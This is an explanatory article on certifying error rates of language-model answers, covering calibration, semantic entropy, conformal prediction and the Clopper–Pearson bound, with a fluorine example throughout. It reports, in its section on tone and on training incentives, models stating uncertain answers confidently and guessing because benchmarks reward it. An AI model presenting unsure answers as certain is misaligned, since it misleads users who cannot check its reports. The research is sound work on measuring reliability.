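# Statistical guarantees against wrong answers in open-ended question answering with language models

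## Why an open-ended answer is hard to certify

Open-ended question answering means answering a question in free text rather than choosing from a list of options. Large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how a passage is likely to continue, now do this for many people, and some of their answers are wrong. Testing a model on questions with known answers measures its error rate only on that test. A statistical guarantee is a proof that, under stated conditions, the error rate on new questions will stay below a limit the user has chosen. The guarantees discussed here are distribution-free, which means they hold for any kind of question and regardless of how the model works internally, provided that the new questions come from the same source as those used to tune the method.

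Statisticians had proved guarantees of this kind for tasks with a short list of possible answers well before language models were widely used. Free text is harder, as the question "Who first isolated fluorine?" illustrates. The answer is Henri Moissan, a French chemist, who did so in 1886. Humphry Davy had tried decades earlier and failed.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program that runs the model draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until it draws a marker that ends the answer. Researchers call this process sampling from the model.

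Suppose, with invented figures and with each name counted as one token, that the model gives "Henri" a probability of 60% as the first token of its answer, "Humphry" 20% and "Moissan" 10%, and spreads the remaining 10% over everything else. After "Henri" it gives "Moissan" 95%. After "Humphry", "Davy" is practically certain. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = p(z₁ | x) × p(z₂ | x, z₁) × … × p(zₙ | x, z₁, …, zₙ₋₁)

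where x is the question and z₁ to zₙ are the tokens of the answer y. "Henri Moissan" therefore comes out 57% of the time and "Humphry Davy" 20%. A user who asks once will probably see the right name. A user who asks ten times will see Davy at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5, odds of 3 to 1 for "Henri" over "Humphry" become 9 to 1, and at T = 0 the program always takes the most likely token. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) lists temperature among the reasons why a batch of sampled answers contains unreliable ones. Setting it to zero makes a model more consistent but not necessarily correct, since a model whose most likely answer is Davy will give that wrong answer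 every time. The strongest models are not usually run at zero. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, runs reasoning models (those that write out intermediate steps before they answer) at 0.6 unless the developer recommends another setting.

### Errors that look like answers

A language model generates right and wrong answers by the same steps, none of which marks an answer as wrong. If asked who first isolated fluorine, it could answer "Humphry Davy" in the same grammar and tone as the correct answer, "Henri Moissan". The mistake is believable because Davy was a famous chemist who also tried to isolate fluorine, and a system that produces likely text tends to make believable mistakes. A reader who needs to ask the question probably doesn't know enough to notice the error.

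The tone of an answer isn't much help either in judging whether it is right. When Anthropic assessed its model Claude Opus 5 in 2026, it found a surprising number of cases in which the model was unsure of an answer but stated it confidently. A numerical confidence would help if it were calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence were right. But *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which models' own probabilities were too high even on wrong answers.

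*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of short factual questions that tests both recall of facts and recognition of gaps in knowledge. The version that replaced it in October 2026 has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, which models answer without tools such as web search. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting ranks first in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% of questions correct and a net score of 67. Under the scoring rule that Artificial Analysis (2025) published with the original benchmark, a right answer adds one point, a wrong answer subtracts one and an abstention counts zero. The model therefore answered 79 − 67, or 12%, of all questions wrong, about one in eight. It declined or answered only in part on the remaining 9%, so more than half of the questions it failed to answer correctly got a wrong answer.

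These are hard questions, since Artificial Analysis removed the ones that models had come to answer too easily. The rate is presumably lower on everyday questions. It also depends heavily on how willing a model is to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it failed to get right, so its errors cannot exceed 4% of all questions. But LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third on this measure, at 8%, which suggests that a low figure can reflect willingness to decline as much as knowledge.

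A model's readiness to answer is easy to change. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* tests each model on 1,000 short factual questions. When the prompt contained only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. When Epoch AI added a few sentences describing the exercise as a guessing game with no penalty for errors, the re-tested models' average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. A benchmark error rate therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the set of questions.

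### Four difficulties

To get from a measured rate to a guarantee that covers the fluorine question, a method has to deal with four difficulties.

**Nobody can list the possible answers.** For a multiple-choice question, a program can score all four options and keep those that pass a threshold. Older guarantees work this way, by checking every candidate. A free-text answer can be any string of any length, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ strings of just ten tokens. Quach and colleagues therefore treat checking every candidate as impossible and sample answers from the model instead. But sampling usually misses answers that the model is unlikely to give. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering "Moissan", a set of twenty samples would include that name about once in 500 attempts. This is Wang and colleagues' main criticism of earlier methods, several of which assume that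 the samples for every question will include a right answer.

**Many wordings are correct.** "Henri Moissan", "Moissan" and "the French chemist Moissan, in 1886" all answer the question. In the invented example, "Henri Moissan" has a probability of 57% and "Moissan" has another 10%, so the model names Moissan at least 67% of the time. The probability of a string can therefore be lower than the probability of the answer it expresses. An answer can also be worded much like the correct one and still be wrong, as with "Humphry Davy, not Henri Moissan", which contains the full correct answer.

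Any count of errors therefore needs an admission rule, which decides whether an answer is admissible, or good enough to count as correct. Quach and colleagues use a function that returns 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for any other. Wang and colleagues score how well an answer matches the reference answer, from 0 to 1, and admit any answer that reaches a threshold set by the user. An exact-match rule with "Henri Moissan" as its reference would reject "Moissan". Both benchmarks above use another language model to grade replies. Epoch AI's grader looks for the correct information within a longer reply and marks the reply correct, incorrect or not attempted, while Artificial Analysis adds a fourth grade for partial answers. A reply that named Moissan and dated the discovery to 1896 could pass under one rule and fail under another. Because a guarantee relies on its admission rule to count errors,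 any answer the rule misgrades is also miscounted in the guarantee.

**It is unknown whether an answer is right when the model gives it.** An admission rule needs a reference answer to compare with, and the user doesn't have one. Every method therefore measures errors on a calibration set, a batch of held-out questions with known answers. The developer runs the model on these questions, applies the admission rule, and uses the resulting errors to set a threshold. That threshold then applies unchanged to the fluorine question.

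Applying the threshold to a new question is justified by exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration questions and the new question could come in any order without changing their joint probability. If someone shuffled the fluorine question into 1,000 calibration questions, its position would give no clue that it was the new one. It would be equally likely to hold any rank in difficulty among the 1,001, and the proofs rely on that symmetry. Quach and colleagues assume slightly more for their method, that all the questions are independent draws from one distribution. A calibration set of sports trivia would not justify using the threshold on a chemistry question, and the questions people ask do drift away from the ones a developer collected.

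**A guaranteed average error rate doesn't show how reliable a particular answer is.** The user picks a risk level, α, which is the highest error rate they will accept, say 10% for questions like the one about fluorine. If the assumption holds, the guarantee limits the average error rate over many questions. Of 1,000 questions, 900 might be easy ones, of which the system gets 2% wrong, and 100 might be about the history of chemistry, of which it gets 82% wrong. That makes 18 errors plus 82 errors, or 100 in all, which meets the 10% limit. The person asking about fluorine has very little protection and can't tell this from the guarantee.

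The standard theorem for prediction sets is marginal in this sense. Quach and colleagues note that its probability averages over the draw of both the calibration data and the new question. With enough chemistry questions in the calibration set, one could get a separate limit on the error rate for chemistry. That would narrow the gap between the guarantee and a single answer but not close it, because an error rate for a group of questions does not determine whether the name on the screen is Moissan.

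### What the user wants certified

The guarantee people need depends on what they ask a model. Someone filling in a form wants one name, so the useful limit is on the error rate among answers given (the share of returned answers that are wrong, excluding abstentions). A system can keep within such a limit only if it may decline to answer. Since a system that always declined would never break the limit, the error rate needs to be read alongside the number of questions the system still answers.

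A historian who can check answers in a library may be content with a short list of candidates. The guarantee then concerns coverage, the probability that the returned set contains at least one admissible answer. Quach and colleagues aim for a two-layer version, in which the developer chooses an error tolerance, which serves as α, and a second small number δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the procedure must return a set with an admissible answer for at least a share 1 − α of new questions. A set containing Moissan, Davy and Ampère counts as a success even though two of the three names are wrong. As Quach and colleagues point out, the guarantee provides little information about any single member of the set. A longer list also makes the guarantee easier to meet, so the size of the set matters as much as its coverage.

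A reader may ask for a page on the discovery of fluorine and want no false claims in it. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* presents a benchmark that uses only short questions, partly because a long reply can contain dozens of factual claims, which makes it much harder to grade. A longer reply is also more likely to contain an error. If a page makes 30 claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the whole page has only about a 55% chance of being free of error. A list of several such pages would not help much, since each might contain a different error.

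For long texts, the unit to certify is the single claim or sentence. Quach and colleagues use a separate admission rule for fragments of a text. In their example, a chest X-ray report, a sentence about an enlarged heart may be correct while the next one, about fluid in the lungs, is wrong. A system can then keep the sentences that pass and drop or flag the others. For the page on fluorine, that might keep Moissan's name and the year but remove a doubtful sentence about his apparatus. The resulting page would be shorter, and in a bad case almost empty.

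## Confidence scores and calibration, 2017–2026

A system needs some way to tell which answers are doubtful before it can remove a doubtful sentence or decline to answer a question. Developers use confidence scores, which are numbers meant to be higher for answers that are more likely to be right. Computing a score doesn't require a reference answer, so a program can do it for every new question.

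### Ways to compute a score

The score that takes the least extra computation is the probability the model gave to its own answer, which the program already calculates as it writes. Each further token can only lower this probability, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones, and many versions average over the tokens to correct for this. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, compared six scores on open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and used the geometric mean of the token probabilities for this one. In the invented example, the two tokens of "Henri Moissan" have a joint probability of 0.57, which gives a score of √0.57, or 0.75. The wrong answer, "Humphry Davy", scores √0.20, or 0.45. This is higher than the 0.10 for "Moissan", a correct one-token answer that scores low only because its wording is unusual.

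Sampling several answers to the question gives a score that depends less on wording. The program draws, say, ten answers and counts how many match the one it is about to return. In Kotte's tests, this agreement score ranked right answers above wrong ones best on seven of eight datasets. The method requires ten extra runs of the model per question, and a mistake the model makes every time gets the top score.

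A user can also ask the model how sure it is, usually as a percentage. This takes one run and works even when a developer keeps token probabilities private. But the percentage is generated text, like the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that training teaches a model how people talk about their confidence rather than how often the model's own answers are right.

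Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed the model a proposed answer and asked whether it was true or false. They measured the model's confidence in its answer by the probability it assigned to the token for "true", rather than by a stated percentage. They found larger models reasonably well calibrated on true/false and multiple-choice questions.

Developers who can run the model themselves can also estimate confidence from its activations, the numbers that each layer computes on the way to the next token. They can use questions with known answers to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether an answer is right. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, use activations without training a classifier. At each layer, they convert the activations into token probabilities and measure how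 much more likely a sampled answer is when the model sees the question than when it does not. They add up these gains over the layers, rescale the totals within the batch of samples, and average the result with the share of samples that give the same answer.

### Semantic entropy on ten sampled answers

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to measure how much meaning varies across several sampled answers to the same question.

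| Sampled answer | Times | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Henri Moissan | 4 | Moissan |
| Moissan | 2 | Moissan |
| It was Henri Moissan | 1 | Moissan |
| Humphry Davy | 2 | Davy |
| André-Marie Ampère | 1 | Ampère |

A language model then compares the answers in pairs and groups two together if each implies the other, given the question. This leaves three groups, with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is

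H = −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.16 bits

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had meant the same thing, and log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, if each had meant something different. Kotte divides the entropy by this maximum and subtracts the result from 1 to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.65 for this batch.

The score depends heavily on the grouping. If the program treated the five different strings as five meanings, the entropy would be 2.12 bits and the score only 0.36, although the model's answers would be the same. Kotte's version grouped only identical strings, and on seven of the eight datasets it ranked answers about as well as chance. Kotte attributes this to the crude grouping rather than to semantic entropy itself.

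Even with perfect grouping, semantic entropy measures uncertainty about the question as a whole, not about a particular answer. The score is 0.65 whether the system returns Moissan or Davy, whereas agreement gives Moissan 0.7 and Davy 0.2. If all ten samples named Davy, the entropy would be 0 and the score 1.

### Calibration and ranking

In symbols, a score s is calibrated if, for every value p,

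P(right | s = p) = p

Few answers share exactly the same score, so researchers sort them into bins, such as 80–90%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average confidence in bin b − share right in bin b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence is off by ten percentage points on average. The figure depends on the bins, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, warn. Suppose half the answers in the 80–90% bin have 81% confidence and are right 71% of the time, and the other half have 89% confidence and are right 99% of the time. The bin averages 85% on both counts, so its gap is zero. Splitting it in two would reveal a gap of ten points in each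 half.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead measures ranking, so only the order of the scores matters. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores get 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1.

Calibration and ranking can come apart completely. Here are two scores for the same ten answers, of which six are right.

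| | Six right answers | Four wrong answers | ECE (ten equal bins) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 60% each | 60% each | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score B | 99% each | 95% each | 0.37 | 1 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot be used to identify the four wrong answers. Score B perfectly separates the wrong answers from the right ones, but anyone who read its values as probabilities of being correct would expect almost no errors.

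Temperature scaling is the standard correction for confidence that is too high or too low. Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that large image classifiers were more overconfident than the smaller networks of the 1990s, and that temperature scaling largely fixed the overconfidence. It uses the same arithmetic as the temperature setting in sampling, but changes only the reported confidence, not the answer. For a single confidence figure, it raises the odds to the power 1/T. At T = 2, a confidence of 95% (odds of 19 to 1) becomes 81% (odds of √19, or about 4.4, to 1). The developer picks the T that makes the known outcomes on a calibration set most probable.

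This correction keeps answers in the same order of confidence at any T, so it cannot improve AUROC. It also cannot move a confidence from above 50% to below it, so the four wrong answers under score B would still be rated more likely right than wrong.

### Measurements from 2026

Recent results for leading models vary widely with the task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unresolved conjectures from geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and estimate its chance of settling each one. It was to include only those it gave at least an even chance. Khaitan and colleagues removed conjectures that had already been settled or had faulty wording, which left 87. The model's average forecast was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). The ECE was 0.51, but the AUROC was 0.71, so the forecasts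 had some value for ranking the conjectures by how likely the model was to solve them. It solved 2 of the 42 conjectures to which it gave 50–59%, and 3 of the 8 to which it gave 80–89%.

Temperature scaling could not correct these forecasts, because all of them were at least 50% and scaling cannot move such a forecast below 50%. The test was also harsh, because a model that picks problems by its own estimate of success will tend to pick the ones it overestimates, and open conjectures are much harder to judge than factual questions. The AUROC is based on only nine successes, several of which were linked problems solved by the same argument.

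On multiple-choice questions the best models did far better. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 unpublished four-option questions and asked 15 models to answer each one and give their confidence as a percentage. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would average 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Claude Opus 4.6 was, if anything, slightly underconfident. But five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. More accurate models also tend to get lower Brier scores, so a low score doesn't prove that a model can spot its own mistakes. All of these models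 now have successors.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of how six leading models misjudge an author's age, analyzed each model separately. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed greatly between models, so a confidence score mostly reflected which model gave it. The task is narrow, but this result and the other two are a reason not to assume that calibration measured on one kind of question will hold for another.

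### Training and grading that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues trace confident errors to how developers train and grade models. They published a revised version with new experiments in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

It begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show that this leads to errors even if the training text contains none. They compare writing a valid answer with an easier task, judging whether a given answer is valid. Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a string if its probability for that string is above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible wrong strings. The test for the judge is an even mix of valid text and random errors. If V is the set of valid strings, then

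error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − d

where d is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted strings and the total they have in the training text. Kalai and colleagues call a small d calibration, but they mean a match with the training text, not a match between confidence and accuracy. Pretraining pushes d towards zero.

The inequality matters most for arbitrary facts. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so it must also make errors when it generates an answer. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This problem does not affect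 facts that recur often, such as the capitals of countries.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but according to the second part of the argument, it often doesn't because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a 20% chance of being right about fluorine, guessing earns it 0.2 points on average and declining earns none. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit. Developers choose between models by such scores, so they end up choosing models that guess.

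The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses L points and a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)L. With L = t/(1 − t), this score is positive exactly when p is greater than t. Guessing is therefore worthwhile when p is above 50% for a penalty of 1, and above 75% for a penalty of 3.

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested how the scoring method affects whether a simple safeguard raises a model's score. Four leading models of late 2025 answered each of 4,326 short factual questions twice and abstained if they judged their two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from 44% of questions to 14%, but it also cut right answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. Once the questions stated the scoring rule,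 the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

Benchmarks may be only one cause of overconfidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to training on human preferences, in which raters often favour a confident, fluent answer over a hesitant one. Changing the benchmarks would leave that incentive in place. Xie and colleagues (2026), cited in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, trace overconfidence to reinforcement learning and find that training on example answers tends to produce calibrated confidence. This fits an older OpenAI result that Kalai and colleagues reprint, in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. If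 training is the cause, changing it may help. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an extra training step before reinforcement learning that improved both calibration and ranking across 16 benchmarks, though only in open-weight models.

Xu and colleagues (2024) gave a more pessimistic reply, proving that no language model can match the correct answer on every possible input. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) concludes that, if this is right, the practical aim is to manage errors rather than eliminate them. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program could avoid ever stating a falsehood by looking up the answers to a fixed list of questions and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Both positions can be true, because a system can avoid wrong answers without having all the right ones.

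Scores on tests that penalise errors have risen. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero on AA-Omniscience. By its figures, GPT-6 Astra reached 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 43 during 2026. But either more knowledge or more caution can raise this score. Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% of the questions right, so its score implies that it got 24% wrong and declined or partly answered only about 9%. Kalai and colleagues also concede that their remedy is limited because real users rarely state a penalty. A model could learn to follow a stated threshold and still guess too readily when nobody gives it one.

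### Thresholds chosen by eye

Declining every answer that scores 0.9 or lower does not limit the error rate to 10%, or to any other level. A developer might choose this threshold because the answers above it in a sample were mostly right. Under score B in the table above, all ten answers pass the threshold and 40% of them are wrong.

Checking the threshold on questions with known answers helps, but a good result can be luck. Suppose 50 answers pass and four are wrong, an error rate of 8% against a target of 10%. A system with a true error rate of 15% would do at least that well about one time in nine. Trying twenty thresholds and keeping the most permissive one that meets the target makes a lucky result even more likely. To turn the observed 8% into a guarantee, the developer would need to add a margin for chance and account for the number of thresholds tried.

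Kotte's experiments show how far confidence and accuracy can diverge. Across the eight datasets, average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while the error rate ranged from 3% to 80%. ECE ranged from 0.05, for extracting data into a fixed format, to 0.61, for questions people had typed into Google. Average confidence was 81% both on those search questions and on a set of trivia questions, so a user could not have told from it that the error rate was 80% on the first set and 44% on the second. The models were fairly small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and none of the scores was confidence stated in words. The grading required an exact match, which probably counted some correct answers as wrong.

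Kotte also tuned simple abstention thresholds on calibration questions, aiming for an error rate of at most 10%. With these thresholds, the error rate exceeded 10% in three to five of the 40 combinations of model and dataset (7.5–12.5%), compared with 90% of combinations when the models answered every question. But the models declined about 85–87% of questions on average, and a developer had no way to know in advance which combinations would miss the target.

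### The case for scores

Methods with guarantees still need a score to decide which answers to keep. Wang, Kuang and colleagues point out that replacing the score leaves the guarantee intact but changes how useful the output is. If a score usually puts Moissan first, a set that meets a 90% coverage target may need only one or two names. A score that ranked candidates at random would force the program to keep nearly all of them. Only the ranking matters for this purpose, because the method sets its threshold from data and does not treat the scores as probabilities. Score B would therefore work well despite its poor calibration, while score A would be useless.

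Calibration can also have a guarantee of its own. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, proved that binning can provide one for a calibration set of limited size. In the simplest version, the developer fixes the bins in advance and replaces every score in a bin with the share of calibration answers in that bin that were right. A standard inequality due to Hoeffding then limits the error. With B bins and n calibration answers in a bin, the true share lies within

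√(ln(2B/δ) / 2n)

of the observed one, for all bins at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. With five bins, δ = 5% and 1,000 answers in each bin, the margin is about five percentage points. Small bins give much weaker results. If Khaitan and colleagues' conjectures were independent draws, the margin would be 25 points for the group of 42 and 58 points for the group of eight.

Gupta and colleagues also proved that, even with unlimited data, no distribution-free guarantee of calibration is possible for a score that varies continuously, as the output of temperature scaling usually does. Binning avoids this problem by allowing the score only a few values, but it cannot make the score better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. With enough data, binning score A would give every answer, right or wrong, a certified confidence close to 60%.

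## Guarantees over a fixed list of answers, 2005–2023

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing a threshold. It returns a prediction set, which is a set of answers instead of a single one, with a proven minimum coverage. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing it in the late 1990s and gave a full account in a 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) credits Papadopoulos and colleagues with a faster version from 2002, which most researchers now call split conformal prediction. This version leaves the trained model unchanged and uses the calibration set only to choose the threshold.

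The method has to score every possible answer, so it suits multiple-choice questions. Suppose the fluorine question comes with four options, one of them correct, and the model gives each option a probability.

### The procedure

Split conformal prediction needs a score that is higher for answers that look worse, the reverse of a confidence score. A common choice is 1 minus the model's probability for the option. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe that comes down to three steps for n calibration questions and a risk level α:

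1. Compute the score of the true answer to each calibration question.
2. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
3. For a new question, score every option and keep each one whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 500 calibration questions and α = 0.1, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, which rounds up to a rank of 451. If the 451st score is 0.80, the program keeps every option that the model gives a probability of at least 20%.

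| Option | Probability | Score | In the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henri Moissan | 55% | 0.45 | yes |
| Humphry Davy | 24% | 0.76 | yes |
| André-Marie Ampère | 16% | 0.84 | no |
| Carl Wilhelm Scheele | 5% | 0.95 | no |

The user sees two names, Moissan and Davy. The set might hold one name on an easier question and three or four on a harder one. With eight or fewer calibration questions, the required rank would exceed the number of scores, so the program would have to keep every option.

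### Why the right answer is in the set 90% of the time

The proof uses the 500 calibration scores and the score of the true answer to the new question, which exists even though nobody knows it yet. We assume for now that no two scores are equal. If the questions are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 501 positions when all the scores are sorted.

The true answer is in the prediction set exactly when its score is no higher than the 451st calibration score. That happens when it holds one of the first 451 positions among the 501. The probability is therefore 451/501, or 90.02%. In general,

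P(true answer is in the set) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

The 450th score would not have been enough, since 450/501 is 89.8%. Ties between scores can only raise coverage. Without ties, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the method does not reach its target by returning far too many answers.

The argument holds even if the model is inaccurate and its probabilities are much too high, because the same faults affect the calibration scores and move the threshold. However, the developer must choose the scoring formula before looking at the calibration questions. If the developer tuned the formula on those questions, their scores would tend to be better than the new question's score, and the 501 positions would no longer be equally likely.

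### What a bad score costs

A score that ranks the options at random still gives 90% coverage, but each option, right or wrong, passes the threshold about 90% of the time, so the average set contains about 3.6 of the four options. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call the choice of score the most important decision in using the method.

Scoring each option as 1 minus its probability gives the smallest sets on average, but tends to give too little coverage on hard questions and too much on easy ones. Another score adds up the probabilities from the most likely option down to the one being scored, so Moissan would score 0.55, Davy 0.79 and Ampère 0.95. This evens out coverage somewhat but makes the sets larger.

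If a model's top answer is right 95% of the time and the target is 90%, the first score must sometimes exclude even that answer, which leaves an empty set. A developer can avoid this by always including the top answer, which can only raise coverage.

### Average coverage and the coverage of one system

The 90% guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over calibration sets as well as new questions. A developer has only one calibration set, and its questions may by chance be easier than usual, which makes the threshold too strict. Vovk worked out how much coverage varies between calibration sets. With 500 questions, α = 0.1 and no ties, the true coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters 451 and 50, which has a mean of 90.0% and a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. Almost half of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and about 7% give less than 88%. Angelopoulos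 and Bates recommend roughly 1,000 calibration questions, which usually keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

A high-probability guarantee, the two-layer kind that Quach and colleagues aim for, allows coverage below 1 − α for at most a fraction δ of calibration sets. Statisticians often call this a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, as *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) notes. Split conformal prediction can provide one if the developer uses a higher-ranked calibration score as the cutoff. For δ = 5%, the 462nd score is high enough. If that score is 0.85, the program keeps every option with a probability of at least 15%, which adds Ampère to Moissan and Davy. Average coverage rises to 462/501, or 92.2%. Vovk also gives a simpler but cruder formula, which requires rank 479.

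The marginal guarantee needs only exchangeability, whereas Vovk's high-probability result assumes that the questions are independent draws from one distribution. Vovk's stronger guarantee suits a company that calibrates a system once and then uses it for millions of questions, since a threshold set from an unlucky calibration sample would affect all of them. The guarantee still applies only to the average over questions. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) restates that no useful distribution-free guarantee can hold for every single question.

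### The Clopper–Pearson bound

The rank of 462 comes from a calculation that also applies to systems that return a single answer. Suppose a system with an unknown error rate p makes k errors on n independent test questions. The probability of making k errors or fewer is

P(Bin(n, p) ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k

where Bin(n, p) is the number of errors in n trials and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i trials fail. This probability falls as p rises, because a worse system is less likely to make so few errors. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which two statisticians published in 1934, is the value of p at which the probability has fallen to δ. The bound is too low only if the system happens to make unusually few errors for its true error rate, and the probability of that is at most δ.

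With no errors, only the first term of the sum remains, so the equation is (1 − p)ⁿ = δ and the bound is

p = 1 − δ^(1/n)

If a model makes no errors in 100 trials and δ = 0.05, the upper bound on its error rate is 1 − 0.05^0.01, or about 2.95%. To certify an error rate of at most 1%, the developer needs 299 trials without an error, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. If one error occurs, the developer needs 473 trials in total.

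The bound also adds the margin missing from the earlier example, in which four of 50 answers were wrong. The observed error rate was 8%, but the upper bound is 17.4%, far above the 10% target. In 500 trials, 38 is the most errors that keep the bound below 10%, and then only just. The rank is therefore 462, which leaves 38 of the 500 calibration answers outside their sets.

### Learn Then Test

The Clopper–Pearson bound applies to a system that the developer fixed before seeing the test results. A developer who tries several thresholds on the same questions and keeps the best one breaks that condition. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) solves this by treating the choice of threshold as a series of statistical tests.

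Their method starts from a loss, which is a number for how bad an output is. For prediction sets, the loss can be 1 if the set misses the right answer and 0 if it does not. The risk of a threshold is its average loss on new questions. For each threshold, the null hypothesis is that its risk is above α, so the developer presumes that every threshold is unsafe until the data give good reason to think otherwise. The strength of the evidence is the p-value, the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the risk were exactly α:

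p-value = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k)

A single threshold passes if its p-value is at most δ or, equivalently, if its Clopper–Pearson bound is at most α. Here are four thresholds on 500 invented calibration questions, with α = 10%.

| Lowest probability the program keeps | Right answers missed | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | below 0.001 |
| 10% | 31 | 0.002 |
| 15% | 38 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 49 | 0.48 |

Each test at δ = 5% has up to a 5% chance of passing an unsafe threshold. With 20 independent tests of unsafe thresholds, the chance that at least one passes is up to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests. With four tests, each p-value has to be at most 0.0125, so only the 5% and 10% thresholds pass.

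Fixed-sequence testing is less conservative. The developer orders the thresholds in advance, usually starting with the most cautious, tests each one at the full δ and stops at the first failure. In the table, 5%, 10% and 15% pass, and the procedure stops at 20%. It needs no correction because it cannot pass any unsafe threshold without passing the first unsafe one in the sequence, and the probability of that is at most δ. The developer can use the 15% threshold, which gives the smallest sets of the three. Split conformal prediction selected the 20% threshold, whose p-value of 0.48 reflects how often a marginal guarantee falls short for a particular calibration set.

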